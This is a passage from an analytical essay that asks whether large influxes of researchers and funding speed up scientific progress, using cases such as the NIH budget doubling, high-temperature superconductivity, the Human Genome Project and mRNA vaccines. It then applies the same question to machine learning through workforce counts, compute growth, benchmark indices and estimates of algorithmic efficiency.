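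This example exaggerates how sudden the change was, but the NIH's success rate for grant applications did fall from about 30% in 2003 to about 20% in 2006. Alberts and colleagues write that it later fell into the low teens. The NIH's own figure for 2013 was higher, at about 17%, partly because the NIH counts an application and its resubmission in the same year as one. The NIH's budget had also lost at least a quarter of its purchasing power since 2003.

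Someone who began a doctorate in 1999 because biomedicine was booming would typically have looked for a permanent job around 2010, long after the boom ended. By 2014, scientists were almost 42 on average when they won their first NIH grant, and the share of grant recipients aged 36 or younger had fallen to 3%, from 16% in 1980. The doubling of the NIH budget can't have caused all of that decline, which took place over more than three decades.

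### Did biomedicine discover more?

Four insiders diagnosed these problems: Bruce Alberts, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences; Marc Kirschner, a prominent cell biologist; Shirley Tilghman, a former president of Princeton; and Harold Varmus, who ran the NIH when the doubling began. They argued that scientists now spent too much time writing grant applications, and that reviewers with so little money to award chose safe projects over original ones. They expected this to delay the most important discoveries.

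Their account of the incentives is convincing, but they based the claim about discovery on their own observations and discussions with colleagues. They also wrote that biology and medicine were, by many measures, in a golden age. CRISPR gene editing, for instance, appeared in 2012, in the middle of the shortage. Work on it had begun years earlier and in several countries, so it is weak evidence about whether the doubling helped or the shortage did harm.

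The number of publications doesn't seem to have risen in step with the money. In 2007 the biophysicist Frederick Sachs found no surge in American biomedical papers to match the surge in funding, although that was probably too early to see the full effect. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared scientists whose NIH applications had scored just above and just below the funding cutoff. Over the next five years, the winners published only about one more paper than the losers, an increase of about 7%. Many of the losers had found other money, so this measures the effect of a single grant rather than of the whole budget.

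The doubling is the hardest of the three cases to judge because it affected nearly everyone in American biomedicine at once, so there is no obvious group of similar scientists to compare them with. We can be fairly confident that it increased the number of trainees and applications, but not that it led to more breakthroughs.

### Jobs, readers and lasting money

In all three fields, the number of researchers grew faster than the number of jobs. This keeps happening because professors train more students than are needed to replace them. Suppose a professor supervises ten doctoral students over a 30-year career. If the number of posts stays the same, one of them can take over her job. For all ten to become professors, the number of posts would have to grow about tenfold in 30 years, or about 8% a year. A new science can grow that fast for a while, but its professors will keep training students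 at the same rate when growth slows.

Readers' attention can't grow that fast either. The *Physical Review* could hire more editors and print six times as many pages, but its subscribers had no more time to read them. Soviet mathematicians also had to compete for readers. Borjas and Doran found larger losses in countries whose mathematicians relied more on international journals, and in those that took in more émigrés.

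Governments could increase funding quickly, but they didn't sustain it for the length of a scientific career. Alberts and colleagues therefore asked Congress to plan research budgets five years ahead. They also wanted laboratories to employ more permanent staff scientists and fewer trainees, so that more research would not automatically mean more people looking for professorships.

The government had already repeated the mistake in physics. In the late 1980s, the National Science Foundation predicted that the country would be short of 675,000 scientists and engineers by 2010. According to Kaiser, the agency considered only the supply of scientists and ignored the demand for them. The number of physics doctorates rose almost to its old peak, then fell 26% by 2002.

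These cases show that a science can use extra people poorly when it has too few permanent posts for them, but not that those people had little to contribute. Giving each of the 336 Soviet mathematicians a permanent post would have added less than 6% to the full-time faculty of the departments that trained America's mathematicians.

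## When has a surge of people and money sped up a science?

American mathematics departments had almost no new jobs for the Soviet émigrés. Superconductivity, which had become fashionable a few years earlier, had room for thousands of newcomers, and for about two years the field advanced faster than ever before. Then progress on its main goal nearly stopped, even though researchers were publishing a record number of papers.

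### The superconductivity rush

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below its critical temperature, which physicists measure in kelvin (K), or degrees above absolute zero. Until 1986 the highest known critical temperature was about 23 K, and most superconductors needed expensive liquid helium to cool them. That year Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory in Zurich, found signs of superconductivity at about 35 K in a ceramic made of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen.

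Any laboratory with a furnace could make similar ceramics, known as cuprates, and physicists everywhere began to try. At an American Physical Society meeting in March 1987, a session of 51 talks on the new materials lasted until after three in the morning. Ceramics researchers joined in. *Mapping ceramics research and its evolution* (2015) describes them teaming up with physicists and rushing out short papers, which averaged 3.5 pages in 1988, compared with five for ceramics papers in general.

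Most of the record temperatures below come from Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*:

| Year | Material | Critical temperature | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | Mercury | 4.2 K | Ordinary |
| 1974 | Niobium and germanium | 23.2 K | Ordinary |
| 1986 | Lanthanum cuprate | 35 K | Ordinary |
| 1987 | Yttrium cuprate | 93 K | Ordinary |
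| 1988 | Thallium cuprate | About 125 K | Ordinary |
| 1993 | Mercury cuprate | 133 K | Ordinary |
| 1994 | Mercury cuprate | 164 K | About 300,000 atmospheres |
| 2019 | Lanthanum and hydrogen | Up to 260 K | About 1.9 million atmospheres |
| 2026 | Mercury cuprate, after pressure treatment | 151 K | Ordinary |

The 1987 result mattered most in practice because it passed 77 K, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, which is cheap. At ordinary pressure, the record rose by 90 degrees between 1986 and 1988, by another eight by 1993, and then not at all for over thirty years.

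To get 151 K, Deng and colleagues squeezed tiny crystals of the 1993 material, cooled them to 4.2 K and suddenly released the pressure, which preserved part of the improvement. The result is fragile, as one sample dropped from 147 K to 143 K after warming to room temperature. Another seemed to superconduct at 172 K, but the team couldn't reproduce it. Song, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K*, claim superconductivity at room temperature under roughly two million atmospheres or more. Other groups need to confirm this, especially since *Nature* has retracted two earlier claims of this kind from a different team.

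The number of papers peaked after most of the progress was over. Barth and Marx, in *Mapping High-Temperature Superconductors*, counted about 65,000 articles and patents on the main family of cuprates by March 2006, nearly all published after 1985. Annual output peaked around 1989 and later fell by 70 to 80%. Most of these papers therefore came out after 1988, when the record temperature for superconductivity at ordinary pressure would rise only eight more degrees before its long stall.

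That comparison is a little unfair, because much of the later research was about understanding the materials or making useful wire from them. *Bridging Superconductors with UN Development Goals* (2024) found that the number of papers mentioning applications of superconductors rose from 44 in 1990 to 551 in 1997 and 1,026 in 2021. Part of the early rise is probably an artefact, since the database didn't include most abstracts until 1991. But it looks as though many people turned to engineering while basic research shrank.

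The crowd of cuprate researchers also overlooked an easier discovery. In 2001, researchers found, largely by chance, that magnesium diboride superconducts at almost 40 K. Chemists had known the compound for about half a century, and if someone had tested it in 1980, it would have beaten that year's record by about 16 degrees. Tens of thousands of papers on cuprates didn't lead to the discovery any sooner, because nearly everyone was studying the same family of materials.

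Theorists have had even less success. In ordinary superconductors, vibrations of the crystal pull electrons into pairs, which then move without resistance. Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer worked this out in 1957, but their theory can't account for the cuprates. Many physicists suspect that magnetism pairs the electrons instead, and Barth and Marx found that papers linking superconductivity to one kind of magnetic order had appeared at about 300 a year. After forty years, physicists still don't agree on an explanation. They are still arguing about whether the "pseudogap", one of the most studied features of these materials, helps or hinders superconductivity. The pseudogap is a state in which some of the electron energies normally available in a cuprate are missing. *Researchers closing the gaps on high-temperature superconductors* (McRae, 2026) reports new evidence suggesting that this state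 competes with superconductivity.

We can't tell how much of the early progress depended on newcomers. Paul Chu, whose group at Houston shared in the discovery of the 93 K material, had studied superconductors since the 1960s, and he is the senior author of the 2026 record. But the results of 1988 very probably came sooner because hundreds of groups were trying different ingredients at once. The boom seems to have quickly used up what Bednorz and Müller's discovery had made possible, without producing another discovery like it.

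### Sequencing the human genome

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with the goal of reading the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. According to the National Human Genome Research Institute, which led the American part, the project took about 13 years and cost the United States about $2.7 billion. Sequencing the first genome accounted for between $500 million and $1 billion of the worldwide cost. By 2003, sequencing a second genome would have cost about $50 million.

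The biggest fall came later. Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, give the estimated cost per genome at the centers that the institute funded:

| Date | Cost per genome |
|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95.3 million |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million |
| October 2008 | $342,502 |
| October 2011 | $7,743 |
| October 2015 | $1,245 |
| May 2022 | $562 |

The cost of sequencing fell about 13-fold in the six years to October 2007, and then more than 900-fold in the next four, when the centers switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. The institute was spending less on sequencing in those four years. Its budget for the centers fell from a peak of $199 million in 2002 to about $123 million in 2008, by which time the number of centers had dropped from twelve to three. Someone comparing spending with progress year by year might conclude that money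 slowed sequencing.

The money had gone into the new methods years before. Wetterstrand and LoTempio's figures for the cost of sequencing mostly leave out what was spent on developing new technology. Schloss recalls in *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond* that the existing methods were clearly inadequate when the project was being planned. The NIH therefore paid for better ones, and invited physicists, engineers and computer scientists to apply. Of the 68 researchers who won technology grants under its calls from 1988 to 1995, 28 had never had NIH research funding before. Some of the 28 may have been young biologists rather than recruits from other fields, but Schloss did not check.

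Outsiders sometimes built things that biologists didn't need, so program staff encouraged them to find a biologist who would use the invention if it worked. Even then, the results were hard to predict. Edward Cox, a biologist at Princeton, got a grant in 1991 to see whether a new kind of microscope could read DNA. He and a physicist colleague became interested in how DNA stretches, and their work led to a machine, put on sale in 2013, that maps very long DNA molecules.

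In 2004, after the Human Genome Project had ended, the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) planned to cut the cost of sequencing a genome 10,000-fold in ten years, to $1,000. The Scientist's *NIH offers $1000 genome grant* describes the plan, which called for a 100-fold cut in the first five years. By NHGRI's figures, researchers met that first goal, with the cost falling about 132-fold between April 2004 and April 2009. By April 2014 it had fallen about 4,200-fold, to $4,920, and it didn't go below $1,000 until November 2019.

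Schloss ran the technology program, so he has reason to favor it, and nobody knows how fast costs would have fallen without it. The method that came to dominate the market began with two chemists at the University of Cambridge, who founded a company in 1998, and it might well have succeeded anyway. But the new machines read DNA in pieces of about 75 to 150 letters, which are much easier to put in order when there is a finished human genome to compare them with. The project had provided that genome and laboratories ready to buy the machines.

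### A vaccine in eleven months

In January 2020, Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19. By December, American regulators had authorized two vaccines against it. New vaccines often take ten years or more to develop, and the previous fastest, for mumps, took about four.

Both vaccines contain messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. A person's cells follow these instructions to make the virus's spike protein, which the immune system learns to recognize. Scientists had been working toward this for decades. *How Did We Get Here* traces the work from the discovery of mRNA in 1961 to the first experimental mRNA vaccines in 1993 and the founding of CureVac, a German company, in 2000. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that altering one of mRNA's building blocks stops it from provoking a damaging immune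 reaction, but few people took much notice. Others worked out how to wrap mRNA in tiny drops of fat so it could enter cells, and how to hold a spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognize.

Lalani and colleagues (2023), in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, found that the American government spent at least $337 million from 1985 to 2019 directly supporting the key inventions behind the vaccines, or under $10 million a year. This included only 34 NIH research grants. The true cost was higher, because the total leaves out spending by private investors and other governments, and $5.9 billion of public money for less directly related research.

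During the pandemic the government spent more than $31 billion, over 90 times as much. According to Health Policy Watch's *U.S. Government Invested $31.9 Billion in mRNA Vaccine Research and Procurement*, 92% went on buying doses, 7% on clinical trials, and less than 1% on manufacturing and basic and translational science combined. The surge funded almost no new ideas, but it brought existing ones into use much sooner.

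It did this partly by making trials very large. Moderna's final trial had 30,420 volunteers, as *Analysing the Launch of COVID-19 Vaccine National Rollouts* notes, and half of them received a placebo. Researchers had to wait until enough volunteers fell ill to compare the two groups. If they need 150 cases and 0.4% of the placebo group catches the disease each month, a placebo group of 15,000 people will produce that many in two and a half months, while a group of 1,500 will take just over two years. In Moderna's trial, 185 people in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group fell ill, an efficacy of about 94%.

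Advance orders also made companies willing to take more risk. A company normally waits for good results from one trial before it pays for the next, and builds up production last. Because governments had promised to buy the doses, companies could overlap these steps and start manufacturing a vaccine before they knew whether it worked.

An Ebola vaccine shows roughly what happens without that money. It fully protected monkeys in a study published in 2005, but nobody paid for a large human trial until the West African epidemic of 2014. The trial produced strong results within about a year. The comparison isn't exact, because Ebola outbreaks had been small and rare, but the delay clearly wasn't due to a lack of ideas.

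Okuyama (2022), in *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*, compares Moderna and its German rival BioNTech with a Japanese company that failed to produce an mRNA vaccine quickly. He concludes that Moderna and BioNTech were faster partly because they had spent years studying mRNA and testing it in people against other diseases. However, the comparison includes only one slower company, and government support also played a part.

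Long experience did not guarantee success either. CureVac had worked on mRNA longer than Moderna or BioNTech, but its first COVID-19 vaccine was only about 48% effective. The vaccine did not use the altered building block that Karikó and Weissman had discovered. That may explain much of the difference in effectiveness, though CureVac also used a smaller dose and faced newer variants of the virus.

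### The chemists who fled Germany

The Nazi dismissals that Waldinger used to study German universities also sent scientists abroad. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) reports that about 2,400 of the roughly 133,000 German Jewish émigrés who had fled by 1944 were academics. It tests whether the émigré chemists made American chemistry more inventive.

Moser and colleagues compared patenting by American inventors in the émigrés' fields with patenting by American inventors in the fields of other German chemists. This was a better comparison than chemistry as a whole, because leading German scientists had worked in both sets of fields, but only one set gained émigrés in the United States. Patenting rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields relative to the others, and NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014) reports that it stayed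 high into the 1950s.

The émigrés might have gone into fields that were about to take off in America anyway. To deal with this, the economists also predicted the émigrés' fields from those of all the chemists the Nazis had dismissed. The Nazis dismissed chemists for their ancestry and politics, not for what American industry would need in 1940. The economists again found a substantial rise.

American inventors who were already in these fields did not become more productive. The growth came from new researchers, whom the émigrés attracted. This fits Waldinger's finding that leading scientists in Germany mattered more to their students than to their established colleagues.

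However, some of the new researchers must have given up other work, which could make the gain look bigger than it was. If two fields each produce 100 patents a year, and the researchers responsible for 13 or 14 of those patents move from the first field to the second, the second will have about 31% more patents than the first, but the total will still be 200. Some recruits probably came from outside the comparison fields, so American chemistry probably did gain overall, but by less than 31% of the patents in the émigrés' fields.

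### Why some surges worked

Four conditions could explain why some of these surges worked better than others: a measurable target, work that many people can divide among themselves, a method that already works, and newcomers with skills the field lacks. The table gives rough judgments, and it includes HIV because HIV lacks a condition that the COVID-19 vaccines had.

| Case | Measurable target | Divisible work | Working method at the start | Newcomers with missing skills | Faster progress |
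|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for better cuprates, 1986–88 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theory of cuprates | No | Hardly | No | Some | Little |
| Human genome | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 vaccines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Few | Yes |
| HIV vaccine | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Émigré chemists | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |

A measurable target seems to help, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. The émigré chemists had no common goal, yet American patenting still rose. Superconductivity had one of the clearest targets in science, a single number that anyone could check, but the record temperature stayed at 133 K for over thirty years. A target probably helps funders most, because it lets them see whether their money is producing results. Congress gave the NIH no comparable measure of discovery when it doubled the agency's budget, which is one reason people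 still argue about what the doubling achieved.

Whether the work could be divided made a bigger difference. One genome center could sequence part of a chromosome without waiting for another to finish its part, and one group could test a thallium cuprate while another tested bismuth. Many theorists can propose explanations of cuprates at once, but it is much harder to divide the work of finding the right one. Even projects that are easy to divide include some waiting that money can't shorten. Moderna's volunteers needed their two doses four weeks apart, and American regulators wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose, no matter how many people took part.

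Newcomers were important in sequencing because biologists needed people who could build optical instruments and write software. The COVID-19 vaccines needed far fewer newcomers because the companies already employed people who understood mRNA. Thousands of scientists from other fields wrote papers about COVID-19 in 2020, but the vaccines hardly depended on them. New skills can also fail to help when there are no additional jobs for the people who have them. Soviet mathematicians knew things that Americans didn't, but they competed for a nearly fixed number of jobs, whereas American industry could hire more chemists.

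A working method looks like the most important condition for a surge to speed up a science. In 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, said she hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Governments and charities have since spent billions of dollars looking for one, and one trial in Thailand had more than 16,000 volunteers, but no regulator has licensed a vaccine. HIV mutates very quickly and hides inside immune cells, and almost nobody clears the infection naturally, so researchers have no successful immune response to copy. More money and larger trials could help them find out sooner that a candidate had failed, but not how to design one that worked.

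Superconductivity provides a similar comparison within a single science. The 1957 theory applies to hydrogen-rich compounds, so researchers could calculate which ones were worth making before squeezing them. Theorists predicted that a compound of lanthanum and hydrogen would superconduct at very high temperatures, and experimenters confirmed it about two years later. Cuprate researchers have no comparably reliable theory, so they have had to search much more by trial and error.

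In the successful cases, a few people had usually found the method before the surge began. Bednorz and Müller had their ceramic, Karikó and Weissman had their altered mRNA, and the genome project started from the DNA-reading method Frederick Sanger published in 1977. Large numbers of people then got results from these methods much faster than the original few could have. The surges are therefore good evidence that adding people and money speeds up the work after a breakthrough, but much weaker evidence that it produces the next one.

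Sequencing is a partial exception, because its expansion also paid for new methods. In 1989, David Deamer and Daniel Branton thought of pulling a strand of DNA through a tiny hole and reading its letters from changes in an electric current. They got an NHGRI grant in 1995 and in 1996 showed that DNA could pass through such a hole. According to Schloss, a company released the first sequencer of this kind in 2015, after two decades of grants to several groups and 12 years after the Human Genome Project ended.

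## Has machine learning advanced faster since its workforce multiplied?

Machine learning has no single measure of progress like the price of sequencing a genome. There is also no agreed count of its researchers, and existing counts have grown at very different rates since 2012.

### Counting the people

For his 2020 master's thesis, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?*, Tamay Besiroglu measured the number of researchers in a given branch of machine learning by counting everyone who had published a paper in it. His count for computer vision rose about tenfold, according to Clancy's article *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* in the newsletter What's New Under the Sun.

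This method counts a student who was once the fourth of eight authors the same as a professor who works only in the field. The count also rises when papers list more people. *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find?*, a forum post, reports that the average AI paper had more authors and more references in 2023 than in 1983, and treats this as a sign that researchers need to know more before they can contribute. Changes in who gets credited could also explain the increase in authors. If a professor starts listing as authors two assistants whom she would once have thanked in a footnote, the count rises from one to three, although the same three people did the work.

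The number of AI doctorates has grown much more slowly. Stanford's AI Index reports that the share of new computer-science PhDs at American universities who specialized in AI rose from about 10% in 2010 to 19% in 2021. The total number of computer-science PhDs grew only modestly, so American universities produced roughly twice as many AI doctorates in 2021 as in 2010.

The fastest growth is at the companies that train the largest models. At some of them, the number of employees has at least doubled every year, according to *Trends in economic inputs to AI*, but that counts all staff, including lawyers and salespeople. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, found that over about a year, sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. One posting can lead to several hires or none, but research staff have probably grown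 more slowly than total staff.

The workforce may have doubled in a decade or in a year, depending on the count. Submissions to the main conferences have grown at a rate between those two, more than doubling at NeurIPS between 2020 and 2025.

### Computers and money

Training compute has grown faster than the workforce by any count. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use an estimate of 4.1-fold growth a year for notable models, which compounds to more than five million-fold over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023. Alex Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two graphics cards. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's data centers had the computing power of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, though some of that capacity was serving customers.

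Spending has grown at a similar pace. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's compute spending has grown fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* reports that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $105 billion by August 2026.

If a company doubles its staff and quadruples its compute every year, after three years it has eight times as many people, each with eight times as much compute. Any comparison of headcount with progress since 2012 therefore also compares researchers who had little compute with researchers who had much more.

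### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Progress is hard to track over many years because models keep reaching the maximum score on old benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes, gets around this by combining nearly 40 benchmarks into one scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

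expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number *a* sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If a benchmark's difficulty is 140 and *a* is 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 should score 27%, one at 140 should score 50%, and one at 150 should score 73%. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests. It fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

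| Release | Model | Index |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |

According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score has grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the increase at from about 8 points a year to about 15. METR, which tests AI systems, instead measures the longest task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Growth in that measure sped up by about 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of the four measures it examined.

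Some of the acceleration may be a recovery from a lull. By Epoch AI's scores, the best model of December 2021 was Google's GLaM, at 109. GPT-4 reached about 126 fifteen months later, a rate of more than 13 points a year. The best score then rose by only a point or two in the next 13 months. Progress may have been fast all along, apart from a pause after GPT-4 that makes the overall trend before April 2024 look slow. But the early scores are very uncertain. Epoch AI's range for GLaM runs from 89 to 116, and at the top of that range the earlier rate would have been about 8 points a year.

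A point also may not mean the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. *General capability*, a forum post, compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. The spacing depends on the formula, and a different formula could make the same benchmark results look like steady progress. METR's measure is a useful check because it has more natural units, and it also sped up, although by less.

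### What changed in 2024

A sudden increase in the rate of progress is hard to explain by headcount. Companies had been hiring quickly for years, and nothing suggests that their research staff grew suddenly in the spring of 2024. Hiring could still have had a delayed effect, since ChatGPT drew many people into the field after November 2022 and a new researcher might easily need a year and a half to become useful. Nobody has published monthly figures for research staff that could test this.

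Growth in compute doesn't explain the change much better, because compute seems to have grown about fourfold a year both before and after it. Revenue grew fastest afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled during 2024 but was growing 7.5-fold a year in 2026, so better models seem to have brought in much of the money.

The best match is a new training method. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a mathematics or programming problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without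 this training.

The dates don't quite match, though, because Epoch AI places the change in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. The method allows only one break, as Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* acknowledges, so the large jump to o1 at the end of the year may have shifted the estimated date earlier.

Progress also seems to have sped up among models without reasoning training. In the same data, their best score rose by 1.4 points in the 13 months to April 2024, then by 10 points in the next ten and a half months. The margins of error are several points wide, so the exact rates are unreliable. But reasoning models probably don't explain all of the acceleration, unless companies were already using them to produce training material for ordinary models.

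Other companies copied the method quickly. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, which scored about four points higher than o1-preview had four months earlier. This is like the search for better cuprates after 1986, when one group found a method and many others soon got results from it. The large workforce helped spread reasoning models, but that doesn't show that a smaller field would have taken longer to invent them.

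Popst, a forum commenter, argues that the acceleration may be temporary, because companies were scaling up expensive new methods from a very low starting point. It had not ended by mid-2026. He also notes that it began at least 18 months before AI tools gave researchers much help with programming, so AI speeding up its own development can't have started it. AI may have begun contributing since then. The website Globaia reports that METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, while cautioning that the public had to rely on METR's judgment more than it would like.

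The index has otherwise risen in a nearly straight line since late 2024, even though companies kept adding people and chips very quickly. If points on the index are a fair measure of progress, machine learning resembles semiconductors, where a rapidly growing research effort kept progress steady.

### Ten times the authors

Besiroglu had found a similar pattern in the years before 2020. He compared his author counts with benchmark results, using 56 measures for computer vision alone. The number of authors had risen about tenfold, but scores were not improving any faster, so he estimated that each researcher was contributing much less. He found the same in language processing and in machine learning on graphs, which are networks of connected items such as the atoms in a molecule.

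This is the most direct comparison of the number of researchers with progress in machine learning, and it seems to count against the idea that the boom sped up progress. Like the chip data, though, it can't show how fast the field would have advanced without the extra people.

Many of the new authors may also have been working on something else. Clancy considers this objection for corn research, where effort rose 6-fold to 20-fold. For researchers to be as productive as ever, the share of research aimed at higher yields would need to have fallen by 83 to 95%, and he doesn't think it fell that far. For a tenfold rise in authors, the equivalent fall is 90%.

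A fall of that size is more plausible in computer vision. After AlexNet, people could use neural networks to look for tumors in scans or cracks in bridges. A team that adapts a standard network to read X-rays might add eight authors to Besiroglu's count without trying to improve scores on a standard test. Accuracy on those tests also can't go above 100%, however many people work on it.

### How much came from better methods

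Several groups have tried to separate algorithmic progress from the effect of extra compute. They choose a level of performance and estimate how much compute methods from different years need to reach it.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. They thought this might greatly understate progress, because it leaves out tasks that 2012 methods couldn't do with any realistic amount of compute. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that methods that saved compute explained four to eleven times as much of the variation in performance as methods that saved data.

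The best-known estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed hundreds of published models and concluded that methods had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Newer models tend to be both larger and better designed, so it is easy to credit better design for gains that came from size. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Whitfill, who argues that correcting for this may cut the estimate about tenfold. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues also gave a lower figure, which depends heavily on how much compute a developer has.

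| Estimate | Task | Fall in compute needed | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet | 44-fold, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | Half every nine months | 2.5 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Language | 22,000-fold, 2012–2023 | 2.5 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language, at 2023 budgets | 3,360-fold, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
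| Gundlach and colleagues | Language, at very small budgets | About 20-fold, 2012–2023 | 1.3 times |

### Two papers by thirty people

To find out which ideas mattered, Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models and removed improvements one at a time. Most of the improvements less than doubled training efficiency, and some made almost no difference. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that a modern Transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as the older long short-term memory design. When they tested all the changes together, the gain was only 7.9 times. The improvements evidently overlap, so a forecaster who multiplied the gains reported in separate papers would greatly overestimate the total.

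The Transformer stood out because its advantage grew with scale. As developers train a language model with more compute, C, its error falls toward a minimum roughly as

error above the minimum = k / C^b

where k and b depend on the design. Suppose b is 0.08 for the older design and 0.10 for the Transformer. The amount by which the Transformer cuts the compute bill then grows in proportion to C^0.2, and a millionfold larger budget makes the saving 16 times as big. In the experiments, the Transformer was about 8 times as efficient at an easy target and 29 times at a harder one. At the compute budgets of 2017, Gundlach and colleagues put the advantage at about 77 times.

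Extending these curves to 2023 budgets, they estimate that switching to an early Transformer made training 352 times as efficient. A better way of dividing compute between model size and data contributed another 3.7 times, and everything else they considered 2.6 times, for a total gain of roughly 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the gain, or 88% together with the better division of compute.

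The better division of compute came from correcting a mistake. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his colleagues advised developers with more compute to use most of it for larger models. In 2022 a team at DeepMind trained many more models and found that developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion. Other researchers later traced part of Kaplan's error to the small size of his test models. Checking this earlier result seems to have mattered more than all the ordinary refinements combined, although such checking sounds like peripheral work.

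Eight people wrote the Transformer paper, and 22 wrote the DeepMind paper. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the work of those 30 people accounts for nearly all of the efficiency gain that their analysis could explain over 11 years, and thousands of other papers account for very little. This is some of the best evidence that machine learning depends on a small core of researchers.

The Transformer depended on many people besides its inventors. It relied on the attention mechanism from Bengio's laboratory and on training techniques that others had developed. Its largest advantages appear only in very expensive training runs, which need chip designers, investors and engineers who can keep thousands of processors working together. Without the boom, the Transformer would have been a much smaller improvement in practice.

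Part of the Transformer's lead over long short-term memory may also come from the number of researchers who worked on it, an effect the experiments can't separate from the merits of the design. Gundlach and colleagues note that researchers took years to learn how to scale Transformers well, and that very few had tried to do the same for the older design. If thousands of people had spent those years tuning long short-term memory instead, the gap might be smaller.

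The team also extrapolated a long way, since the test models had at most 29 million parameters and 2023 budgets were about a million times larger than the smallest ones in the fit. When they made the difference between the exponents 25% larger or smaller, the total gain changed, but the two main innovations still accounted for most of it. They didn't test better training data, which might be where a large staff helps most, or changes that make training more reliable. They also excluded reasoning models, which an estimate they cite treats as equivalent to ten times as much training compute.

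Their result also affects how we should interpret a steady rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose nobody invents anything after 2023, but developers keep training modern Transformers with more and more compute. Efficiency would appear to grow by about 63% a year when measured against the older design, because the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, but it wouldn't grow at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. An economist who used the first measure could wrongly conclude that a growing workforce was producing a steady flow of new ideas.

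### Separating people from computers

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, tried to divide the credit between people and computers over five decades. They used the formula

output = A · K^0.2 · L^0.8

where K is computing power, L is the number of people and A covers everything else. Doubling the number of people multiplies output by 1.74, while doubling computing power multiplies it by only 1.15. It would take 16 times as much computing power to match a doubling of people. Douglas and Verstyuk conclude that labor is underappreciated, and that the need for skilled researchers will grow as chips improve more slowly.

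Douglas and Verstyuk based these exponents on company payrolls, not on AI's record. In a competitive market, a firm hires until one more worker would add only as much to its output as the worker is paid. If the exponent for people is 0.8, the firm reaches that point when payroll equals 80% of its value added, which is its revenue minus what it buys from other firms. In 2017, American research and development companies spent about 80% of their value added on payroll, which implies an exponent of 0.8 for people and leaves 0.2 for computers.

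This method avoids fitting the exponents to the data they are meant to explain, but the figure may not suit AI. The 2017 data cover every kind of commercial research, including drug development, and predate the largest training runs. Value added also excludes the cost of rented equipment. Suppose an AI company earns $1 billion in revenue and pays $600 million to rent computers and $320 million to its staff. Its value added is $400 million, so payroll is 80% of it, and computers get an exponent of 0.2 even though the company spends almost twice as much on them as on people.

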